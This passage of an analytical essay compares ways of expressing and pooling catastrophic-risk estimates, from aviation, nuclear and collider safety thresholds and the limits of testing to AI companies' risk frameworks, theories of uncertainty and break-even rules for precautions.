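| 10% and 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

A serious argument for averaging log odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts are combined before or after they see new evidence whose strength they agree on. Suppose the experts at 10% and 1% both learn of a warning sign that they agree is ten times as likely if the danger is real. By Bayes' theorem each multiplies their odds by ten, which takes them to 53% and 9%. Averaging their log odds gives 3.2% before the news and 25% after it, which is also a tenfold increase in the odds. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 5.5% before the news and 31% after it, but revising the 5.5% directly gives 37%.

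Despite this objection, averaging probabilities is consistent as long as the decision-maker also updates each expert's weight according to how well that expert predicted the evidence. The more worried expert had considered the warning sign about 1.7 times as likely to appear as the other expert had, so its appearance is a reason to trust the worried expert more. Shifting the weights from 50:50 to about 64:36 makes the average of the revised figures 37% as well.

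Averaging log odds has tended to score slightly better than averaging probabilities on ordinary forecasting questions. It makes sense when each expert has weighed all the arguments but has different evidence, since an expert who gives a very low figure may know something that the others don't. But experts' answers to ordinary questions are rarely as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, and people who disagree that much about extinction seem to have different models of the world rather than different facts. In that case, a decision-maker who needs an expected loss should average the probabilities.

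When experts disagree about a risk, the general method is to work out the quantity that matters under each expert's figure and average the results, which is sometimes safer than averaging the risks themselves. Suppose two engineers put the yearly risk of a dam's collapse at 5% and 0.05%. Their figures imply average lifetimes of 20 years and 2,000 years, so someone who trusts them equally should expect the dam to last 1,010 years. Averaging the probabilities gives about 2.5%, which would imply only 40 years, and averaging the nines would imply 200. But for someone deciding whether to live below the dam this year, the quantity that matters is the probability of collapse this year, so 2.5% is the right figure.

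### Where log odds do better

Nines barely separate a 90% risk from a 99% risk, whereas log odds put them about one unit apart. The two scales are closely related, since

log odds of safety = *n* + log₁₀(1 − *p*),

where *n* is the number of nines and *p* is the risk. The last term is negligible at a risk of 1% and grows without limit as the risk nears 100%.

Zamalloa-Chion's *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* mentions another convenience of log odds. Exchanging an event for its opposite only changes the sign of the log odds, so people get consistent answers whether they ask about doom or survival. Nines do not have this property. If one expert puts the risk of doom at 99% and another at 50%, averaging their nines of safety gives a 70% risk, but averaging the logarithms of their chances of survival gives a 93% risk (7% survival). Averaging log odds gives a 91% risk whether the calculation uses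 the odds of doom or of survival.

But Tao's rule for adding safeguards together doesn't work with log odds. A 50% risk has log odds of safety of 0, and a precaution that fails 10% of the time has log odds of about 0.95. Together they leave a 5% risk, whose log odds are 1.28, not 0.95. Nines add exactly, since the 50% risk has 0.3 nines, the precaution adds 1.0, and the remaining 5% risk has 1.3. Log odds are also no better than nines for choosing between programmes. Cutting a risk from 99% to 90% and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% each add about one unit of log odds, but the first cut removes 9 percentage points of risk and the second removes 0.9.

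An analyst may therefore need all three scales for one decision, and should convert between them as the calculation requires.

| Calculation | Scale to use | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a precaution against a single chance of disaster | Probability | Subtract the risks and multiply by the harm |
| Total risk from several separate routes | Probability | Add the risks, if they are small |
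| Independent safeguards that must all fail | Nines | Add the nines |
| Safeguards with shared causes of failure | Probability | Add the shared and separate parts, then convert |
| A small independent risk that someone runs *k* times | Nines | Subtract log₁₀(*k*) |
| Average time to disaster under a constant hazard | Nines | Multiply by ten for each nine added |
| Expected loss when experts have rival models | Probability | Average the risks |
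| Revising a risk after new evidence | Log odds | Add the logarithm of the likelihood ratio |

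## Setting a safety threshold and showing that it is met

Deciding whether to go ahead with an activity requires a safety threshold as well as a risk figure. Someone must choose the threshold, and someone must show that the activity's risk stays below it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the choice as one for engineers, companies, regulators and the public to make together, because setting the threshold too high leads to deaths and setting it too low holds back inventions. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted far more danger than an airline could today.

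### Thresholds already in use

Airliners have to meet some of the strictest thresholds in engineering. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, groups failures by how much harm they would do and matches each group with a phrase and a range of average probabilities per hour of flight.

| Effect of the failure | Term | Chance per flight hour | Nines per flight hour |
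|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 3 to 5 |
| Major: distress, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million | 5 to 7 |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury for a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion | 7 to 9 |
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less | 9 or more |

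The figure of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed such faults one severe accident per ten million hours. Because checking every hazard against a single total proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours. In nines, the accident rate gives six, the tenth caused by system faults adds one, and the division by a hundred adds two, for a total of nine.

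The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. If an aircraft only just met it for all hundred kinds, a passenger on a ten-hour flight would have six nines of safety against them combined, three fewer than the stated limit.

The FAA requires more than a calculated probability of one in a billion. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and the agency gives the calculation little weight if experience suggests that the failure can happen. However, it may accept a result up to three times the limit, a difference of about half a nine, so Tao's tenths of a nine would be finer than aviation needs.

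Makers of other safety equipment use a scale very close to Tao's. The standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, for equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. A glossary by the software company itemis gives the range for each level.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Nines per demand | Chance of failure per hour of constant use | Nines per hour |
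|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 2 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 5 to 6 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 to 3 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 6 to 7 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 to 4 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 7 to 8 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 4 to 5 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 8 to 9 |

For equipment that has to work only when something goes wrong, the safety integrity level (SIL) is the number of nines, rounded down. The hourly figures look much stricter mostly because each covers only one hour. A year has about 8,800 hours, so eight nines per hour is about four nines per year. A SIL 4 shutdown system offers roughly the same if the plant needs it once a year, the most frequent use that the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs allows for the on-demand scale. Quoting a number of nines without its unit may therefore mislead readers by a factor of nearly ten thousand.

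The SIL figures cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A mistake in a program or a specification is present from the start, and itemis says that nobody can meaningfully give it a probability. IEC 61508 therefore also prescribes how engineers develop and check the equipment at each level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals by comparing reactor risks with other risks. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Three Mile Island accident led the agency to define how safe a reactor should be. In 1986 it adopted two objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1%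 of the risk from all other causes.

Engineers can't easily check a pump or a valve against objectives like these, so the agency's advisers proposed simpler targets. These included less than one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years (four nines) and less than one large release of radioactivity in a million (six nines). The advisers also wanted at least nine melts out of ten to end without a large release (one nine). Counting in nines makes it easy to see that a plant that only just met the targets for melting and containment would have 4 + 1 = 5 nines against a large release, one short of the six. The NRC insists that all these figures are "goals", not limits. The British nuclear industry has a firmer upper limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), it treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and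 one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

With a shared scale, a buyer can compare shutdown systems from rival makers, and an inspector can check a maker's calculation against a level the maker did not choose. For a one-off risk, the main benefit is probably that a regulator can publish the limit before the risk is estimated. Neither the regulator nor the people who want to go ahead can then quietly relax it when the estimate arrives. The physicists who assessed a new American collider in 1999 had no limit set in advance.

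### The Brookhaven dispute

Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. The Sunday Times reported that a "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Critics feared that the collider would make strangelets, which might convert the planet into strange matter. The same fear was later raised about the Large Hadron Collider.

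Kent lists five conditions that must all hold for this catastrophe to happen. Stable strange matter must exist, some of it must be negatively charged, and RHIC must be able to produce it. A piece must then survive being slowed down by ordinary matter and go on to absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction. The theoretical arguments against the existence and production of such particles convinced most physicists.

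Two groups also used astronomical evidence. Wit Busza and three colleagues, who wrote the laboratory's safety report, relied on the Moon's survival. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years and should have destroyed it if they could make dangerous strangelets. A group that included Arnon Dar and CERN's Alvaro de Rujula relied on the number of supernovae, because strangelets that destroyed stars would cause more supernovae than astronomers observe. Each group calculated upper bounds on the risk from ten years of running. With about six billion people alive, those bounds give the following maximum numbers of expected deaths.

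| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound for ten years | Nines | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable | 2 in 100 billion | 10.7 | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed quickly | 2 in 100 million | 7.7 | 120 |
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed slowly | 2 in a million | 5.7 | 12,000 |
| Moon, less favourable | 2 in a million | 5.7 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 5.0 | 60,000 |

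Dar's group concluded from the bound of 2 in 100 million that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The number comes from dividing ten years by the bound, but that gives the time over which a risk at the bound would add up to one expected catastrophe. A collider that ran for 500 million years at that risk would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The mistake is easy to see with Tao's rule for repeated risks. Five hundred million years is 50 million runs of ten years, and repeating the risk that many times subtracts 7.7 nines of safety, leaving none of the 7.7 that the bound gives for a single run.

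Busza's group made a similar mistake. In its first report, it described the other group's result as a hundred million times below the value needed for safety, but a risk that much higher would mean one expected catastrophe every five years. It also gave bounds from the Moon ten times weaker than those in the table, and described even 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

In 2015 Kent suggested how such able physicists might have made their mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly have been destroyed. But the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a lower rate, as with the white dwarfs in the Large Hadron Collider debate. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on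 average, with a 37% chance of making none.

Busza's group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them. In its revised report, the group declined to say what risk was acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments, which it thought sufficient. As Kent understood it, however, the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

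No outside body had set a risk limit for RHIC when it began running in 2000. By contrast, Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, American agencies often act when a private company's activity has a one in a million chance of killing a single person. Courts offered little protection either, because federal agencies are immune from most lawsuits and the main exception allows only claims for damages after the harm, which couldn't help if the experiment destroyed the world. Johnson would let judges review such decisions beforehand, because an agency that wants to run an experiment is badly placed to judge its risk.

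### How small the risk would have to be

The two groups had calculated upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero, as Kent stressed. But he argued that a bound is reassuring only if people would go ahead knowing that the true risk equalled it. A risk of 2 in 100 million means an expected 120 deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If people dislike gambling with large losses, as is usually assumed, that small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths.

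Multiplying the probability by the world's population is the ordinary calculation of expected loss, though De Rujula told New Scientist that it was "absurd". Anyone who rejects it needs another way to decide whether 2 in 100 million is small enough. The intuition behind his remark is understandable because an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack is about as low. But swimmers accept that risk for themselves, whereas the collider exposed six billion people without asking them.

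Kent derived an acceptable figure from British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident until it was below one in a million per year. Such an accident might kill about five people, so the policy allows 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the world's population of six billion gives an acceptable yearly risk of extinction of about 10⁻¹⁵, or 15 nines. The bound of 2 in 100 million for ten years is 2 in a billion per year, about two million times this limit. Kent also estimated that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives if we count the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years, which lowers the acceptable risk to 10⁻²² a year.

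These figures depend on some debatable choices. Starting from the board's strict limit of one in 100,000 would give 10⁻¹⁴. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of the research. Kent accepted that benefits could justify a higher risk, but the laboratory would then have had to argue that the risk was worth taking, after telling the public it was negligible.

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to accept any risk smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is roughly one in a billion per year. The supernova bound narrowly fails that test. Kent also objected to the test itself, because a danger that people can't avoid is no reason to impose another on them. The test's reasoning would also excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year, because natural causes kill far more people.

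The main problem with Kent's threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ is that hardly anyone could show that an experiment meets it. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument limited any claim to about six nines. Kent thought that further theory and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds a great deal. He was probably right, but adding another nine nines would be much harder. Taken literally, his threshold would forbid almost any experiment for which someone can describe a route to disaster. His calculation is more persuasive as evidence that the margin the physicists found comfortable was far looser than the rules for a waste dump.

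### How much testing can prove

Testing can't prove that an airliner meets its threshold either. Suppose a device fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. We can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below *p* after about 3/*p* trials without a failure. At that confidence level, *n* trials without a failure establish about log₁₀(*n*) − 0.5 nines of safety, and each further nine takes ten times as many trials.

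| Claim | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 10,000 demands (SIL 4) | 30,000 demands |
| Below 1 core melt in 10,000 reactor-years | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Below 1 failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years to complete the last of these records, and one failure would increase the flying time required by more than half. The world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, which would be too few to show that they meet the much less strict nuclear goal even if no reactor core had ever melted.

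The same rule applies to the Moon. The physicists set their bounds at the level where the Moon would have met one dangerous strangelet on average. For 95% confidence, the average has to be three, so each bound should have been three times higher.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, worked out what this means for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side would not shorten the testing needed to show nine nines. Two programs with 4.5 nines per hour each would have nine together if they failed independently, and 11 years of testing could establish 4.5 nines for each. But only a record of joint failures could confirm that they fail independently, and collecting it would again take 340,000 years. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and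 Nancy Leveson, students wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as programmers remove faults. These models needed impractical amounts of testing too.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after watching it run for *t* hours without failing. They calculated that the chance of it running for another *x* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *x*). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is only 50%, and it takes 99 such years to be 99% sure of the next. Anyone more confident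 than this must be relying on something other than the failure-free run. Littlewood and Strigini considered good working methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and found that each helps but that all of them together still fall well short of nine nines.

Yet airliners have become extremely safe. According to the National Academies, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years at the 2022 rate before being in a fatal accident. A threshold can improve designs even if nobody can prove in advance that a design meets it. But airliners became this safe partly because people investigated crashes and corrected their causes, which nobody could do after an extinction.

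### What takes the place of trials

When engineers can't run enough trials to show that a system is safe, they measure how often its parts fail and combine the rates in a fault tree to estimate the risk for the whole system. The result depends on the parts failing independently, so the FAA recommends three searches for shared causes of failure. These cover equipment installed close together, outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and errors in design or maintenance that could affect several parts at once. For complex software, inspectors rely heavily on how the manufacturer specified, wrote and checked it.

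Companies in many industries then present the evidence as a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. The National Academies points out that such an argument holds only while the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered. This limitation is serious for a machine that nobody has built before.

Another approach is to split a claim that is too strong to check into weaker ones. In 1980 the NRC's advisers doubted that, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, anyone could show with high confidence that cores melt much less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. They therefore set separate limits on the probability of a melt and on the probability of a large release after a melt. Two modest claims are easier to examine than one of six nines. However, an earthquake that damages both the core and the containment would undermine multiplying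 the two probabilities.

For an event that can happen only once, much of this evidence is missing. The physicists at Brookhaven relied on theory and the Moon's survival under cosmic-ray bombardment, and those at Los Alamos relied on theory and deliberately pessimistic assumptions. An argument from physical law can support more nines than any test, but the chance that the argument contains a mistake limits how many.

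### Abilities in place of probabilities

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. For example, a company promises to take stronger precautions once a model can give a certain amount of help with a cyber attack. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this uses ability as a stand-in for risk and often ignores things that affect the harm, such as how many people would attempt an attack. The same test score can therefore correspond to very different levels of risk.

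In the fullest review of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On stating how much risk they would tolerate, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and nearly all the others scored below 10%.

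No company combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of such a harm would be too high. xAI gave a figure for misuse of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gave none for loss of control. No company set a numerical limit for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model.

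The low scores partly reflect the reviewers' standard. The reviewers worked at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk models, and they scored the companies against a framework that SaferAI had helped to develop. They also assessed written promises, not companies' practice. But their finding that none of the documents contained a probability is hard to dispute, because it is a simple matter of fact. Policies have changed since the review. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped its cyber category, for which the company had never settled on a threshold.

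Several companies judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' conduct, and Anthropic's allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without those safeguards. One more such model may add little harm, but if every company measures from a baseline that the others have just raised, the total risk can climb without anyone crossing a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to the frog in slowly heating water.

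California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specify a severity of harm but no probability. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, the laws concern risks that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own published framework. It sets no common limit for all companies, so a company that makes vague promises runs less risk of a fine than one that makes exact promises.

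Anterola and colleagues propose such a common limit for cyber attacks. Stronger safeguards would become compulsory once a model could complete the whole 32-step intrusion used in their risk estimate within a fixed computing budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero after a single success, so one lucky run is still enough. A model that fails ten attempts in a row may also still be dangerous, because that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

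### Whether AI should have numerical limits

When a company decides that its precautions are sufficient, it accepts the remaining risk, even if it never says how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit figure would let outsiders question that decision and notice if the company later relaxed its limit. Anterola and colleagues add that when companies' thresholds can't be compared, each company is under pressure to match the least strict rival.

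*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI with industries that set numerical limits on risk. Its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, writes that a well-run refinery routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew on a mission, but its astronauts are volunteers. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The author knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

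The comparison is loose, as the author admits, because it sets the risk from a whole field over many years against a yearly limit for one plant, but its conclusion would hold even after a large correction. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100 is more than a thousand times the three in a million that Compton reportedly regarded as the limit for the Trinity test. Forecasts that differ by a factor of eight can therefore be on the same side of a safety threshold.

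The main objection is that nobody can measure whether a company meets such a limit. Its staff would have to estimate the probability themselves, and they could adjust doubtful assumptions until the answer was low enough. Because the estimate would rest on guesswork, outsiders couldn't check it by repeating it, as they can with a test of ability. Some harms, such as violations of basic rights, are also difficult to express as a probability and a severity. And a precise limit may lead people to trust a poor estimate too much, as happened with Rasmussen's figures for reactor deaths.

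These are good reasons not to rely on a number alone, and aviation and nuclear regulators don't. The NRC's advisers arranged their goals in levels, from a general statement about public safety down to the rate of core melts, with each level easier to check than the one above. A government could do the same for AI by setting the largest expected harm it will accept and deriving from that limit the test results that call for particular safeguards. This seems feasible for cybercrime, where the government could gradually check the derivation against records of incidents, but biological attacks are too rare for such a check.

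Nobody yet knows how to turn a test result into a probability of loss of control. A limit of one in a million per year would therefore amount to a ban on building superintelligent AI for now, because no company could show that it complied. MIRI's author would welcome that, and argues for an international agreement not to build such systems until people know how to do so safely. A government that wants a ban can defend it on those grounds, but it should call the limit a ban, not a safety standard that a careful company could meet.

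## Deciding when no single figure can be defended

A government that asks its advisers how large a risk is may get a range so wide that nobody can defend any one number in it. For example, the tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction by AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The government must still decide what to do, and it often can, because many decisions would be the same whichever number in the range was right.

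### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. They can calculate some from general principles, such as the chance of throwing a six, and take others from records, such as the chance that a building will burn down. He called the rest estimates, which people make when they have no valid way of grouping a case with others. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision with too few close parallels to tabulate. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A firm can insure against risk, turning an unpredictable loss into a regular cost, but not against uncertainty.

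John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He did not count roulette as uncertain, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain. But he wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

Daniel Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people treat the two kinds differently. In one of his examples, two urns each contain 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the second. A person wins $100 if a ball of the right colour comes out.

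Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Someone who prefers it when red wins seems to think red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn. If she also prefers it when black wins, she seems to think the same about black. But the two chances must add up to 100%, so no probability fits both choices.

Ellsberg tried such bets on leading economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson's answers were consistent with a single probability. Others gave answers that no single probability could fit, and kept to them after thinking it over. One of them was Leonard Savage, whose answers violated his own axioms of rational choice.

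Ellsberg thought such people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. His rule takes a weighted average of a bet's value on the best estimate and its value in the worst case. With weights of 80% and 20%, a bet on either colour from the second urn is worth 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $0 = $40, so the person is acting as if red and black each had a 40% chance.

Across 39 experiments of this type, slightly more than half of the participants, on average, avoided the unknown odds. But when Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let people choose which event to bet on, a large majority were indifferent to whether they knew the odds. Part of the difference may be that people who choose the event have no reason to suspect the experimenter of having rigged the urn against them. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative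 sample* reports that people also tend to treat unknown chances as closer to fifty-fifty, and so give extreme events too much weight. People who hear only that nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe may therefore imagine a much larger risk than any expert does.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to quantify uncertainty without relying on a single probability. He separates randomness, such as which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides. Most real questions involve both. For instance, researchers might find that AI models recommend tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises but still not know how far real leaders would follow that advice. He thinks ignorance makes up most of the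 uncertainty about existential risk from AI.

His main example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank.

| Measure | Meaning | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The strength of the evidence for the outcome | 1/6 (one side certainly has a star) |
| Plausibility | Whatever the evidence does not rule out | 4/6 (three more sides might have one) |
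| Probability | A guess that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones | 1/3 |

The terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. An analyst can record all three measures in what Lohn calls a confidence triplet, which consists of certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The three parts add up to one, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is the sum of the first and third. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two.

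Lack of evidence for an outcome therefore doesn't count as evidence against it. In another of his examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury has 80% Belief in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation isn't evidence either way.

The same probability can come from very different triplets. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of extinction by AI might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which implies strong evidence against extinction and no ignorance. Or she might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which implies almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn shows that the sceptical and concerned groups whose forecasts differed 250-fold could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagreed only about the evidence against it. He doesn't think they did,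 since the groups gave different arguments, but nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

The formula for probability gives odd results when the evidence is one-sided. If an expert has 15% certainty of catastrophe, no evidence against it and 85% ignorance, dividing 0.15 by 0.15 gives a probability of 100%. The formula works for the die because the unseen sides may well resemble the seen ones, but nobody can assume that the unknown part of AI's future resembles the known part.

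Lohn also explains how to combine expert assessments. Suppose expert A puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and expert B puts it at 20%, and both assign all the remaining probability to no catastrophe. If the assessments are independent, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other.

| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
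| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Yager's rule treats it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief in catastrophe is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

A third method, logarithmic pooling, is for experts who have judged the same evidence differently. With no ignorance and equal weights, it averages their log odds. The results also depend on what the analyst thinks the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

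| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
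| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

So the same two answers can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Dempster's rule also has a hidden assumption, because it matches Bayes' theorem here only if both experts started at 50% and found evidence that lowered their figures. If they both started at 10% and independent evidence raised their figures to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem gives 28%, while Dempster's rule still gives 4.2%.

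Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when experts disagree strongly. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so Dempster's rule makes it certain. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance, which is much more sensible.

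Lohn concedes that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that asking for Belief is as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as asking for a probability. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. This is good advice and takes almost no extra effort. The combination rules are harder to recommend for a decision, because the choice of rule can affect the result more than what the experts said.

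He also expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate "more aggressive policy action". They would be a poor reason for it, because total ignorance gives every claim a Plausibility of 100%, including the claim that restricting AI would cause a catastrophe.

### The break-even rule

A decision-maker can often do without a single figure by working out which figures would change the decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has a probability *p*. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pL*, so the precaution is worth taking if *pL* is more than *C*, or

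*p* > *C*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Spending $1 million to prevent a loss of $1 billion breaks even at a risk of one in a thousand. The money is worth spending if experts' estimates of the risk range from 1% to 20%, but not if they range from one in a million to one in 10,000. In either case, the decision can be made without settling which expert is right.

Few precautions remove a risk completely. If a precaution removes only a share *r* of the risk, the break-even risk rises to *C*/(*rL*). Elliott Thornley (2026) makes a related point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, which is that the chance that a particular action averts the disaster matters, rather than the chance of the disaster itself. An action with almost no effect may be a waste of money even if disaster is nearly certain.

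The next table applies the rule to extinction by AI. The costs and effects are invented, and the loss is set at $1,000 trillion, a little less than a decade of the world's economic output. Many people would value the loss far higher, which would lower every break-even risk.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even risk | In nines | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
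| Research and inspection | $100 billion | 10% | 0.1% | 3.0 | Worth it | Worth it |
| Delay | $5 trillion | 50% | 1% | 2.0 | Not worth it | Worth it |
| Long ban | $40 trillion | 80% | 5% | 1.3 | Not worth it | Not worth it |

On these assumptions, the dispute between superforecasters and experts affects only the delay. Nines make the arithmetic easy. The loss is 10¹⁵ dollars and the research programme costs 10¹¹, a ratio of 10⁴, or four nines. The programme removes only a tenth of the risk, which subtracts one nine, so it is worth its cost if humanity has fewer than three nines of safety.

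The cost and effect of a precaution may be as uncertain as the risk. If the research programme removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even risk would be 1%, and the programme would be as contentious as the delay. A precaution that made the danger worse would not be worth taking however high the risk. Advisers who argue only about p(doom) may therefore overlook a disagreement about cost or effect that matters more to the decision.

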